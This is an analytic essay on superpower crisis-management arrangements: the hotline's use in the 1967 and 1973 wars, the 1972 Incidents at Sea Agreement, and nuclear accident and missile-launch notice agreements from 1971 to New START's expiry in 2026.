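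Meanwhile, the State Department had called in the Israeli ambassador to demand a cease-fire. Israel, which by now held the Golan Heights, was ready to stop. Tension in the Situation Room eased when live television from the Security Council showed that Israel had accepted the UN's terms. The President's staff then included that news in a hotline message to Kosygin.

Miller concludes that at this moment the line intensified the crisis. It did deliver an ultimatum to the President at breakfast. But Moscow had issued a veiled public threat the evening before and had broken off relations with Israel two hours earlier, so it would have found another way to threaten Washington. Without the hotline, the threat might have arrived more slowly, but so would the five replies and counter-replies that dealt with it before noon.

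The speed also had a drawback. Moscow told a KGB officer in Washington to sound out an American diplomat over lunch about how the United States would react if Soviet forces intervened, but the leaders had settled the matter by lunchtime. Simon and Simon point out that if the morning had gone badly, Soviet leaders would have had to decide without the diplomat's answer.

### 1971, 1973 and 1979

Evidence about later crises is much thinner, and the messages were less friendly. Accounts of the 1971 and 1979 messages come largely from the Americans who sent them. Henry Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 he and an aide drafted a hotline message to Moscow "to keep up the pressure". President Carter claimed to have sent the toughest message of his presidency over the line after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Miller, who cites both, remarks that the hotline's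 creators did not intend it for applying pressure. A stern warning can still prevent a miscalculation if it gives the other side accurate information about what will happen next. Without the texts and the Soviet reactions, nobody can tell whether these messages did.

General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev and President Nixon exchanged thirty messages in October 1973, of which Simon and Simon count only eight sent by hotline. Five were sent on October 23, after Israel had ignored a cease-fire that Moscow and Washington had arranged. Brezhnev wrote of "treachery" but added that he trusted Nixon to see the agreement carried out, and Nixon promised to do so. The other three were sent on October 26 and 27, when Brezhnev again asked Nixon to honor his promises and Nixon reported that Israel had let supplies through to an encircled Egyptian army.

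On October 24, 1973, Brezhnev proposed a joint Soviet–American force to police the cease-fire and wrote that he might otherwise send Soviet troops alone. The United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of its five levels of military readiness, and Brezhnev waited eight hours for a reply. This was the nearest thing to a superpower confrontation since the Cuban missile crisis, but the two leaders used their ordinary channels instead of the hotline.

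Those channels were faster by then, but leaders still used the hotline. Simon and Simon (2020) argue that choosing it conveyed something in itself. A leader who sends a private message on a line reserved for emergencies is, they argue, asking the other to set suspicion aside for a while and offering to do the same. They expect this to work only if both leaders see the situation as a crisis, the messages stay private, and the two do not already trust each other personally enough to make the line unnecessary. On their account, Nixon and Brezhnev were on good terms when the 1973 war began and turned to the hotline only as their trust wore out.

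This would explain why Moscow took Johnson's word about his carriers after disregarding the same denial from his diplomats. But it may also simply be that officials take a complaint more seriously when it comes from a president. The trust of October 23 also didn't last. A day later Brezhnev was threatening to act alone, and by the time he returned to the hotline the worst had passed. Simon and Simon chose two crises that ended well. As they say, this is a reasonable way to begin such research, but it can't show whether the hotline would have helped in a crisis that ended badly. Their own earlier study, in 2017, reached the contrary conclusion that Moscow regarded the hotline as one diplomatic tool among many. They cited Kosygin, who refused Johnson's offer of yearly summits on the grounds that Johnson could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk.

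Declassified records show that on June 10, 1967, the American president and his advisers sat in the Situation Room deciding how to answer a threat of war that had come over the hotline, and that they sent their answer over it too. This contradicts Greiner, the historian in the DW article, who says that the two sides activated the original teletype a few times for testing but never used it in an acute decision. The article adds that leaders used the telephone in 1967 and 1973. Greiner's claim is closer to the truth for October 24 and 25, 1973, when leaders faced acute decisions but sent no messages over the hotline.

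### False warnings

A mistaken report of an attack is the clearest example of the danger the hotline was meant to reduce. In November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the American warning system and appeared as a large Soviet missile attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused more false alarms. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American launches that had not happened, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be wrong.

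Thacher's list of reported hotline uses, which runs from the 1967 war through 1971, 1973 and the Cyprus crisis of 1974 to Afghanistan, includes none of these episodes. This is weak evidence that the hotline went unused in them, because the list comes from press accounts and the official number of uses was classified. Simon and Simon count eleven known occasions when the hotline was used during the Cold War, more than twice as many as Thacher names. This record therefore leaves open whether either government sent a hotline message about a false warning.

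The timings of June 10, 1967, suggest why the teletype would have been a poor way to check whether a warning was real. Kosygin's three messages that morning took between 12 and 21 minutes to get from the Moscow operator to the President, even though Johnson was already awake and at work. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries. A leader who received a warning and asked about it over the teletype would have used up most of that time before the other side had read the question, and would then have had to decide whether to believe the answer. The line was better suited to a government that knew it had launched something by accident and wanted to say so. Thacher thought that even then the teletype could have passed little more than a message prepared in advance. In all three years, the people watching the warning systems dealt with the errors themselves.

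### Ending a war that nobody wanted

Schelling thought the hotline might matter most after deterrence had failed. He expected that a general war would probably start by accident or against the will of those fighting it. Stopping it would be harder and more important than anything a modern country had attempted, and the enemies could not do it without some way to talk to each other. They would also need to communicate to keep a war small, since each side has to know which limits the other is observing. Leaders are unlikely to improvise such a channel during the fighting, so it has to exist beforehand.

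This is a strong argument for having a hotline, but the actual one was badly built for the purpose. In 1983 a Harvard group warned that it might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange". Thacher called the existing links "strictly pre-attack systems" and wanted a dedicated satellite in high orbit, backed up by scattered radio stations. In 1991 Desmond Ball judged that the existing line would not survive a nuclear exchange. Miller writes that the line would have failed when the two sides most needed it.

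These situations differ, and Ball's verdict doesn't cover all of them. The hotline might well have worked after a single accidental launch or in the first hours of a war at sea, when there was still something to save. It was for preventing a nuclear war and perhaps for stopping a very small one. The two governments could have paid for a line able to survive an attack, but their three upgrades only made it faster and more reliable in peacetime.

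### Seldom needed, or of little use?

If a measure was rarely used, it may have been ineffective or simply not needed, and only the few occasions of real danger can show which. On those occasions the hotline did have an effect. Schelling's own description of it as "not a great idea, just a good one" seems about right for one week in June 1967. That week, an explanation reached Moscow over the hotline before a rumor could, messages sent over it persuaded Soviet officials to check an accusation they had been broadcasting, and two leaders used it to get from an ultimatum to good wishes in a little over three hours.

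Comparable benefits are much harder to find after the Six-Day War. In 1973 the hotline carried about a quarter of the leaders' messages and none on the worst days, and the known messages of 1971 and 1979 were meant to apply pressure. Governments were expected to use the line more as danger rose. They did so in the Six-Day War, once the shooting had started, but not in October 1973. On balance, the hotline looks more like a measure that was seldom needed than a worthless one, but nearly all of its demonstrated benefit comes from those six days in 1967, when it still had an advantage in speed that it soon lost.

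The hotline's survival does not show whether such measures lasted because they were cheap or because they served both sides' interests, since the hotline was very cheap and plainly served both. Miller calls it an insurance policy, and it was reasonable to keep paying its small cost even in years when no crisis required it. But Ball, who had studied the details of the hotline, doubted that it would still work once a major war had begun.

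## The Incidents at Sea Agreement

Leaders used the hotline only a few times, but American and Soviet warships met constantly. The 1972 naval rules therefore had many more chances to fail, and a captain could often gain something by breaking them. That makes them a harder test of the skeptics' claim than the hotline.

### Collisions and mock attacks

In the 1950s, most of the dangerous encounters were in the air. American aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to locate radars. McKinney (2019), reviewing *Incidents at Sea*, the historian David Winkler's book on these encounters, writes that more than a hundred airmen died. In July 1960 the United States fired a Polaris missile from a submerged submarine, and Moscow began to take its own navy more seriously. It first sent out spy ships built like trawlers, which followed American aircraft carriers and got in their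 way. The spy ships were unarmed, so a collision with one was unlikely to lead to a battle.

By the mid-1960s Soviet warships were harassing American ships all over the world. In a paper for the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), Winkler describes Soviet crews aiming weapons at American carrier groups, firing flares, shining searchlights to blind American crews and cutting across ships that were launching aircraft or refueling. Americans harassed Soviet ships too. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who later led the US Navy, had played chicken with a Soviet frigate in the Baltic in 1962, and he wrote that "it took two to play the game". The Soviets protested most about American jets that buzzed their ships.

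On May 10, 1967, the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with a Soviet destroyer in the Sea of Japan, and the next day another Soviet destroyer ran into the *Walker*. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, suggested that Washington consider letting its ships open fire when challenged in this way. In the spring of 1968, President Johnson's administration instead proposed talks. Moscow did not respond, even though a Soviet bomber making passes near the carrier USS *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea that May, killing its crew.

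Moscow accepted in November 1970. A Soviet destroyer had collided with the British carrier *Ark Royal* the evening before, and Soviet sailors had died, but Winkler doubts that any bureaucracy could have reacted so fast. He gives more weight to longer-term pressures. The Soviet Navy had grown quickly and had put officers in their early thirties in command of new missile ships. During the talks, a senior Soviet captain told an American delegate that the navy was worried about these officers' judgment and wanted "some controls". The Soviet merchant fleet had also grown, and American ships and aircraft could harass it. These motives are plausible, but Winkler drew them mostly from American witnesses, and McKinney complains that his book uses almost no Russian sources.

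### What the rules required

The two delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. The agreement requires commanders to obey the international regulations for preventing collisions, which cover steering, lights and signals for all ships. It also adds rules for rival warships. Pedrozo (2012) sets out these rules article by article in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*.

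- **Approach.** Ships near each other stay far enough apart to avoid any risk of collision. They do not hinder the other side's formations, or its ships while they are refueling or launching aircraft.
- **Surveillance.** A ship may follow and watch another, but it may not endanger or "embarrass" the ship it is watching, which at sea means forcing it into an awkward maneuver.
- **Threats.** Nobody simulates an attack, launches objects toward a passing ship or lights up its bridge. Pilots do not perform aerobatics over ships or drop anything hazardous near them.
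- **Signals.** Ships in sight of each other announce what they are doing with agreed signals, and ships exercising with submerged submarines show a signal to warn others.
- **Warnings.** Each side gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of anything it plans on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft.

A protocol of May 1973 extended the ban on simulated attacks to nonmilitary ships.

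The agreement also established a procedure for complaints. A navy takes its complaint to the other side's naval attaché, the officer who represents his service at the embassy, so the two navies can deal with it without going through the foreign ministries. Delegations of naval officers meet once a year to review the incidents still in dispute.

The agreement went beyond good seamanship by prohibiting mock bombing runs on ships, which a pilot could make without breaking any rule about steering or lights. Its duty to avoid collisions did repeat what good seamanship already required. Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, made a similar point in 2011 when the *Financial Times* asked him whether Washington needed such an agreement with China. He replied that it already had one, called the rules of the road.

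### What the negotiators left out

The Soviets wanted fixed distances that ships and aircraft had to keep from each other. The Americans refused, and Winkler gives two reasons. American ships made hundreds of port visits abroad where they let the public on board, so Soviet intelligence could examine them easily, while American intelligence had to get close to Soviet ships at sea. American officials also worried about setting a precedent for the wider negotiations on the law of the sea. The Soviets gave way but kept raising the subject at the annual reviews. Some American participants later told Winkler that the proposal was probably benign and addressed a real concern.

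The agreement also has no rules for encounters between submarines, again because the United States insisted, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The likely reason is that a submarine depends on staying hidden, and its captain can't keep an agreed distance from another submarine without revealing that he knows where it is. The only clause about submerged submarines places the duty on surface ships.

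The agreement also covers only the high seas, so its rules do not apply in territorial waters. This became a problem in the 1980s, when the two governments disagreed about what a warship could do close to shore.

These omissions support the skeptics more than anything else in the agreement does. Washington kept out the two provisions under which it would have lost the most intelligence or secrecy, which partly explains why the rules were easier to keep. Without fixed distances, each captain had to decide for himself how close was too close. The Japan Institute of International Affairs notes that the agreement relied on commanders' self-control, which the Soviet Navy feared its young captains lacked.

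The agreement still set no distances in 2016, when a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet complained about the omission. Moss, a historian at the US Naval War College, argued in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that the United States should reconsider setting distances. Radar and satellite navigation make them easy to measure, and ships no longer have to be close to spy on each other. An American captain who must defend his ship against "hostile intent" also has only seconds to judge a low pass by an attack jet.

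### How many incidents?

Writers often claim that the agreement cut incidents from about 100 a year to about 40. Pedrozo says the number had fallen by that much two years after the agreement took effect. His only source is a 2009 article in the journal *China Security* by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral who wanted a similar agreement with China. Pedrozo does not say who counted the incidents, what qualified as one or which year the figure of 100 describes. He also dates the *Walker* collisions to May 1968, a year late. The claimed drop may well be right, but it is too poorly documented to support an argument unless the original count is found.

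Winkler's *Incidents at Sea* uses either a much stricter definition of an incident or a much less complete record. According to Bogart's review, the book lists some 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972, or about nine a year. If there were 100 a year in the late 1960s by the same standard, three years would have produced more than Winkler found in twenty-seven. The book lists over 300 incidents from 1972 to 2016, or about seven a year. The decline may be larger than these figures show, because the later total includes encounters with China, and navies that can raise complaints at a yearly meeting have more reason to record incidents.

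Even so, Winkler concludes that incidents became rarer and less serious after 1972. John Lehman, the secretary of the navy, said in 1985 that they were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, but he gave no figures. Lehman was building a bigger fleet to fight the Soviet one, so he had no obvious reason to make the Soviet navy look good, although his own department ran the agreement he was praising.

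It is harder to show that the agreement caused the decline. Two annual figures aren't enough to date the start of the decline. Both navies might have told their captains to behave after Moscow agreed to talk in 1970, or after the delegations met in 1971. The agreement was also one of nearly a dozen signed at the Moscow summit of May 1972, when relations were improving in many fields. And dangerous behavior can decline without an agreement. The spy flights of the 1950s became less common around 1960 because satellites could gather much of the same intelligence.

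However, better relations were probably not the whole explanation, because the old harassment does not seem to have returned for good after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The US government said it did return in April 1980, around the USS *Harlan County*, a ship sent to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. But five years later, after some of the worst years of the Cold War, Lehman still thought the number of incidents was low.

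Lehman's specific examples are better evidence than his general claim. He told reporters in 1983 that when a form of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans would raise it at the next annual meeting and "those practices stopped". The Soviets had complained about how American fighters flew up alongside their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures, as Winkler recounts in his article for the Naval Historical Foundation. If Lehman was right, each navy changed its conduct because the other had objected through the agreement, and an improvement in the general mood would not explain such specific changes.

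### The Mediterranean, October 1973

Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War. They were on the high seas, so the agreement's rules applied in full. Pedrozo says no serious incidents occurred between the two navies, "thanks in part" to the agreement.

This is an impressive result for an agreement seventeen months old, especially since the leaders were not using the hotline on the worst days. But a calm outcome doesn't show how much the rules contributed to it. Captains who thought they might have to start firing within hours had their own reasons to avoid collisions. The rules also didn't stop a ship from following an enemy carrier at a safe distance with its missiles ready. They reduced the chance that somebody would mistake a stunt for an attack, but they didn't make a real surprise attack any harder.

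### The Korean airliner, 1983

The agreement did not cover the shooting down of Flight 007, since its rules protected military aircraft, not airliners. It did apply in the following weeks, when Soviet ships interfered with American ships searching the Sea of Japan for the wreckage. According to the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, whom Winkler cites, the interference ended after the Americans warned the Soviets to "cut it out".

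At the annual review in May 1984, the Soviet delegation was unusually open about what its ships had done. Ronald Kurth, an American admiral who attended many of the reviews, remembered that the Soviets "really, really did everything possible to preserve the agreement". He said this in an interview years later, and there is no Soviet account to compare it with. The episode is still good evidence for the managerial view described earlier. One side broke the rules, the other complained, the behavior stopped, and the two navies discussed it at their next meeting. Neither punished the other.

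### The *Kitty Hawk*, 1984

In March 1984 a Soviet submarine and the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* collided in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required all ships to keep clear of one another, arguably including surfaced submarines, but almost none of its rules applied to submerged ones. The signals for submarine exercises wouldn't have helped, because they warn the other side about submarines training with a fleet, not about an enemy submarine hunting it.

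The annual review took place two months later, but Kurth's account of it concerns the airliner and doesn't show how the navies dealt with the collision. The *Kitty Hawk* collision is the skeptics' best case from these years. A submarine following a carrier was practicing to sink it, and the two governments had set almost no rules for such encounters.

### Major Nicholson and the 1985 review

The agreement's rules did not apply to the shooting of Nicholson, an army officer, in East Germany, so the case can show only whether the annual review could survive a demand for retaliation. The evidence on this is thin. Lehman still praised the agreement in 1985, so it had not lost its supporters in the Navy Department, but his praise doesn't establish whether the review went ahead on time or whether Washington changed the arrangements to show its anger. Winkler's list of the shocks the agreement survived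 includes the 1973 war, Afghanistan, Flight 007 and the Reagan administration's hawkishness, but not Nicholson's death. For this case, we can say only that the agreement itself remained in force.

### The Black Sea, 1988

In 1979, President Carter began a program of sending ships and aircraft to challenge what Washington considered excessive claims over coastal waters. Early in 1988, Soviet ships rammed two American warships that had sailed close to the Crimean coast to exercise "innocent passage", the right of ships to cross another country's territorial sea without threatening it.

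Pedrozo lists this episode among the agreement's problems, but the ships were in waters its rules did not cover. The agreement's annual review was still useful. At that summer's review, a Soviet admiral complained that such voyages were "unnecessarily provocative". Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, who led the American delegation, agreed and afterwards recommended that the United States back off. The two governments settled the dispute in September 1989 at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The Soviet Union accepted that warships had a right of innocent passage, and the United States accepted that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right so provocatively.

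The rules did not cover the worst naval clash of the late Cold War, but two admirals could discuss it at the yearly meeting. Mustin's recommendation may not have been decisive, since relations between the two countries were improving quickly by then.

### Why it lasted

Winkler thinks the annual reviews and the attaché channel were essential, because naval officers could treat a near miss as a professional matter. The Soviet Navy had another reason to protect these meetings. It had long ranked low among the Soviet armed services, and the agreement made it the only service with its own relationship with its American counterpart. When the American delegation first arrived in Moscow in 1971, its hosts promised to spare it the usual obstructions because the navy was running the visit. In 1980 the Soviet delegates kept pointing out that their service was not the one that had invaded Afghanistan.

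Lynn-Jones reached a similar conclusion in a 1985 article in *International Security*, calling the agreement "a quiet success for arms control" in the title. He emphasized that both navies wanted to avoid accidents, that the agreement had modest aims, and that officers could settle complaints out of public view. Skeptics also point to the modest aims, but they think these explain the whole record, whereas Lynn-Jones counted them as one reason the agreement worked.

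The decision to hold the 1980 review shows these motives at work. Washington was furious about Afghanistan, and Pentagon officials had considered postponing the meeting or moving it to Vienna even before the *Harlan County* incidents. Then the navy itself suggested a ninety-day delay. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against it because a postponement might allow Moscow to claim that the United States had breached the agreement and would have to renegotiate it, and because the review was the proper place to complain about the *Harlan County* incidents. The delegation went to Moscow two weeks later.

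Cifrino's advice fits the view that governments keep an agreement because they would lose by ending it. The United States had obtained the terms it wanted in 1972, and a new negotiation would presumably have reopened the question of fixed distances. Washington showed its anger by cutting back on hospitality. Visiting Soviet officers had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 their hosts took them to the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in suburban Virginia.

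The prestige that Winkler describes may explain why Soviet admirals defended the agreement, but it doesn't show that the rules made anyone safer. A navy that values meeting the Americans as an equal would keep attending the meetings even if they achieved nothing.

### What the navies gave up and what they gained

Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, is less admiring. According to the summary of his talk in the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?*, both governments cared most about reducing incidents in the way that best suited their other military aims, and the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation". The American position on distances and submarines supports his first point. Both navies kept following each other, collecting intelligence and preparing to sink each other's ships.

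But Zhang's second point is less damaging than it sounds, because the agreement's purpose was to change the form of confrontation. Crews who watch each other from a mile away are still adversaries, but they are less likely to kill someone by mistake than crews whose ships scrape hulls. Zhang later endorsed Winkler's *Incidents at Sea* (2017), commenting that the two biggest naval rivals "still managed to find a way to coexist at sea".

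The main drawback of the rules was that they limited freedom of action somewhat, which mattered more to Moscow than it might appear. Lynn-Jones and others saw Soviet harassment as a policy tool for showing displeasure when Western ships came near the Soviet coast and for impressing uncommitted countries by publicly challenging the Americans. American pilots gave up some ways of intimidating Soviet ships. Washington also gave the Soviet fleet a status it had not earned by most measures. Pedrozo cites this concession of status as a reason not to offer China the same terms.

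In return, each side got fewer dangerous encounters, fewer damaged ships and someone to call about a reckless captain. The agreement therefore imposed a small burden on each side, and it changed what captains did, so it was not purely symbolic. Moscow valued the agreement enough to sign similar ones with eleven other countries by 1996. Counting incidents cannot show how much the rules reduced the danger of war.

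### The rules since 2021

The US–Russian reviews continued after the Cold War, sometimes with gaps of several years. The pandemic prevented a meeting in 2020. The most recent review that either navy appears to have announced took place in Moscow on May 25, 2021, the agreement's forty-ninth anniversary, according to the US Navy release *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual Consultations* (2021). The two countries suspended high-level military contacts that autumn, and Russia invaded Ukraine a few months later.

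The United States and Russia agreed in February 2026 to restore high-level military contacts, as CBS News reported in *U.S. and Russia agree to resume high-level military-to-military communication*. Their announcement did not mention the naval reviews, so it is unclear whether they have resumed. The reviews had continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and a gap of five years would be a serious failure even if the agreement formally remains in force. The US–China maritime talks modeled on the reviews were still being held in November 2025, in Honolulu, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2025).

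Norway has maintained its own version of the agreement. Its officers discussed their 1990 agreement with Russian counterparts in Moscow in December 2025 and planned to meet again in November or December 2026, according to Interfax's *Норвегия планирует до конца года провести переговоры с Россией по безопасности* (2026). The Norwegian military also holds weekly talks with Russia's Northern Fleet. The Russian embassy said these arrangements were not working fully and blamed Norway and its allies. Norway borders Russia and has supported Ukraine, so bad relations alone cannot explain why the American reviews seem to have stopped.

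An agreement doesn't guarantee good behavior. Britain also signed one with Moscow during the Cold War, but in April 2026 a Russian fighter flew within six meters of the nose of a British surveillance plane over the Black Sea, and another came close enough to trigger emergency systems that switched off the plane's autopilot, according to CBS News' *U.K. spy plane "dangerously intercepted" by Russian military jets over Black Sea* (2026). In July a Russian patrol aircraft flew low past the carrier HMS *Prince of Wales* in the Norwegian Sea and dropped many sonobuoys, floating devices that listen for submarines, near the ship. Cakirtekin (2026), in *UK fighter jets intercepted Russian aircraft in Norwegian Sea, says Defense Ministry*, reports that the Russian crew did not answer British calls. If these British accounts are accurate, Russian pilots were doing what the 1972 rules forbade them to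 do to Americans. London released a video of the April encounter and complained to the Russian embassy, a much more public response than the quiet handling that Lynn-Jones admired.

Denmark has no such agreement and has had similar incidents. In September 2026 its armed forces said that a Russian ship had fired signal flares at a Danish helicopter photographing a Russian frigate near Gedser, at the country's southern tip. Russia replied that the helicopter had been flying toward its warship and had ignored radio calls. Each government summoned the other's ambassador. In October the Russian embassy said that Moscow had repeatedly offered Denmark an incidents-at-sea agreement but that the offer "did not meet with understanding" (Vedomosti, *Дания отказалась от предложения РФ по предотвращению инцидентов в открытом море*, 2026).

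The newspaper presents this as a refusal in its headline but gives only the Russian version. If Denmark did turn the offer down, it did so even though such an agreement would have required little of it. After the British encounters, Denmark might also reasonably doubt that signing would change how Russian pilots fly.

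## Notices of nuclear accidents and missile launches

Launch notices should be easier to keep up than good behavior at sea, because a government gains very little by hiding a routine missile test, while a captain can gain something by breaking the naval rules. Three agreements cover these notices: the Accidents Agreement of 1971, the 1987 agreement on risk reduction centers and the 1988 launch notice agreement. Russia says it and the United States still exchange launch notices, although New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

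### Reporting accidents and false warnings

A working group attached to the SALT talks drafted the Accidents Agreement. The text published by the U.S. State Department covers possible detonations and certain missile tests. Each government must also report immediately if its warning system detects unidentified objects or there are signs of interference with the system, when either "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". Governments send urgent messages over the hotline and may choose their own channel for everything else.

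In the agreement's first article, each side promises to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use "as it deems necessary". Any government would do this anyway, so the promise is about as shallow as possible by Downs and colleagues' measure.

The duty to report a false warning is more demanding. A government has to admit that its sensors failed or that it can't identify something in the sky, and a rival might learn from this where the system is weak. But the duty is still easy to keep, partly because the text lets the government decide whether the event was dangerous enough to count. After Petrov dismissed the false alarm of September 1983, his superiors could have reasoned that the risk had passed and that they had nothing to report.

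### From crisis center to message service

The risk reduction centers that opened after 1987 mainly pass on notices, a narrower role than the one first proposed. In 1983 a group led by the US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centers that would watch around the clock for anything that might lead to a nuclear incident, keep the two sides in touch during an act of nuclear terrorism and host discussions of nuclear doctrine.

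*Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports two explanations for the change. Some American commentators suspected the Reagan administration of trimming the plan to keep Congress out of the negotiations. CIA reports from the time suggest instead that the American delegation proposed several roles, including notices of military exercises, but that the Soviet side insisted on a strictly nuclear one. Either way, the two governments settled on something less demanding than the senators had wanted, as the skeptics would expect.

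The centers' work later expanded. Since January 1990 they have carried at least 14 days' warning of one major exercise a year involving heavy bombers, under the *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990). By 1997 the American center was also handling reports on conventional forces and chemical weapons, and in 2013 the United States and Russia began using their centers for notices about cybersecurity. Both governments thus built on a modest arrangement, which the skeptics' argument gives no reason to expect but doesn't rule out.

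### One launch notice, step by step

The earlier agreements left gaps. Under the 1971 agreement, a Soviet missile test that began and ended inside the Soviet Union required no notice. A hazard warning under the naval rules didn't have to identify the hazard as a missile. The 1988 agreement closed both gaps for long-range missiles. Under the text published by the U.S. Department of State, a notice works like this:

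1. The government planning the launch sends a notice through its center at least 24 hours ahead. The American center is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defense.
2. The notice contains the planned date, the launch area and the coordinates of the area where the missile's payload should come down. The sender decides how large to make that impact area.
3. Staff at the receiving center translate the notice and pass it to the agencies that need it, including those that run the warning systems.
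4. The notice stays valid for four days, counting from the planned date. If the launch slips within those days or the sender cancels it, no second notice is due.

If the receiver's satellites detect one missile rising from the named area and heading for the named target, its warning crews already have a harmless explanation. The notice doesn't explain several missiles, or one flying in another direction. It also cannot prove that a launch is harmless, but a country planning a surprise attack is unlikely to begin with a single missile that it announced the day before.

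A country that announces a missile test gives up some secrecy. The other side can move ships and aircraft to observe the test, and the sender can no longer use an unannounced launch to frighten somebody. But the 1988 notice doesn't have to include the missile's type or purpose. The 1991 START treaty required more, including the radio frequencies on which a test missile would transmit its flight data and whether the sender would encrypt that data. Those details help a rival study the missile, while the 1988 notice gives it only enough information to recognize the launch.

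### Why announce what satellites can see?

A skeptic can object that the other side would detect the launch anyway. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf 2019) explains that the two countries built their arms treaties on the assumption that each would watch the other with its own satellites and remote sensors. If each side can see the other's missile tests, a notice tells it little that it would not have learned a day later.

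A satellite can detect a launch without revealing the reason for it, and an explanation is most useful before the launch. On January 25, 1995, Russian radars, which were working properly, picked up a Norwegian research rocket. Norway had told the Russian Foreign Ministry about the launch in advance, but the message never reached the warning crews. Gottemoeller and Zhukov recount that President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases from which they could order a nuclear strike.

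Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that the Russian center would have delivered the message if Norway had been able to use it. This is plausible because the center is part of the Ministry of Defense, but it is still a guess, and Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, is not a neutral judge of the centers. The case also shows that a notice can fail even when the sender does what it is supposed to do. Norway gave its warning, but one Russian ministry did not pass it to another.

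Visibility also helps the agreement last. If one side launched a missile without notice, the other's satellites would detect it within minutes, so neither has to wonder whether its rival is cheating. This visibility, which is the skeptic's best point about launch notices, partly explains why they have needed no inspectors.

The centers can also carry messages that no treaty requires. On September 11, 2001, the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, the same alert level as in October 1973, when Washington had wanted Moscow to notice. This time it wanted to keep Moscow from misreading the alert. The Pentagon's own link to Moscow was down, and Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the center to tell the Russians that the alert "is not directed at Russia". The message was sensible, but it probably didn't prevent a crisis, because relations were good at the time. President Vladimir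 Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush and offer help.

### How many messages?

The American center exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow in its first year. By its tenth anniversary it had sent and received 15,000, in support of nearly twenty agreements. Operators also test the line every two hours.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov obtained detailed figures for 2017 to 2022 from the center's director, Jody Daniel. The center handled about 5,000 messages in 2022. Roughly half concerned conventional forces in Europe, and many of those came from countries other than Russia. About two-fifths concerned New START.

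| New START notices | From Russia | From the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,035 | 1,172 |
| 2018 | 941 | 1,479 |
| 2019 | 854 | 1,514 |
| 2020 | 825 | 1,295 |
| 2021 | 677 | 1,027 |
| 2022 | 891 | 1,182 |

These totals show that both governments kept the system running and that their staffs were used to it. Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that the totals don't measure how much danger it removed. Most New START notices were bookkeeping about weapons that the treaty limited. The figures don't count notices under the 1971 or 1988 agreements separately, so they cannot show how many launches the two sides announced, or whether either reported an accident or a false warning. Armitage's message is close in spirit to the 1971 agreement, under which each side agreed to keep its actions from being misread after an unexplained nuclear incident, but the message concerned an alert, not an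 accident.

### From the invasion of Ukraine to the end of New START

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Putin put his nuclear forces on what he called a special duty regime. New START notices continued, and the 2022 total was about a fifth higher than the 2021 total. That autumn, while Western governments worried that Moscow might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, Russia told the United States in advance about its annual nuclear exercise, Grom. State Department spokesman Ned Price said such notices "ensure we're not taken by surprise", according to TRT World's *Russia notifies US of expected 'Grom' nuclear drills*.

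In the first days of the war, however, Washington had postponed an intercontinental missile test of its own. American officials could have sent a notice and gone ahead, but they evidently did not fully trust it to prevent a misunderstanding. They seem to have thought it safer not to launch at all at the most dangerous moment.

In February 2023 Russia suspended New START and said it would not return unless the United States stopped supporting Ukraine's defense. The United States kept sending New START notices on its own until June, hoping to draw Russia back, and then stopped. Both governments said they would continue to give notice of missile launches under the 1988 agreement, and the centers' operators kept testing the line several times a day.

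New START expired on February 5, 2026. Putin had offered to observe its main limits for another year, but Washington never formally replied (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). The launch notices seem to have continued. A month after the treaty expired, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov told the Russian state news agency that the 1988 agreement was working (RIA Novosti, *Соглашение с США об уведомлениях о пусках ракет работает*, 2026). After Russia tested its Sarmat intercontinental missile in May, the Kremlin's spokesman said that it had "of course" notified the United States (TASS, *Russia notified US, other countries of Sarmat tests*). In August the Russian Foreign Ministry said that the two countries were exchanging notices.

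All three statements come from Russia, which has an interest in looking responsible. But the United States could easily have denied them. By August it was publicly pressing other countries to announce their launches, so it had a strong reason to expose any Russian failure to do so.

The notices that stopped differed from those that continued in what each government stood to lose, which favors the defenders' explanation. The skeptics' explanation fits the lapse of the burdensome limits and the survival of notices that took little effort, but it does not account for the New START notices. Sending one took no more effort than announcing a launch, yet about two thousand a year stopped once the treaty they served was in trouble. Moscow could withhold them to put pressure on Washington because they helped the United States check the limits. Withholding launch notices would have put Russia's own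 forces at greater risk of being misread.

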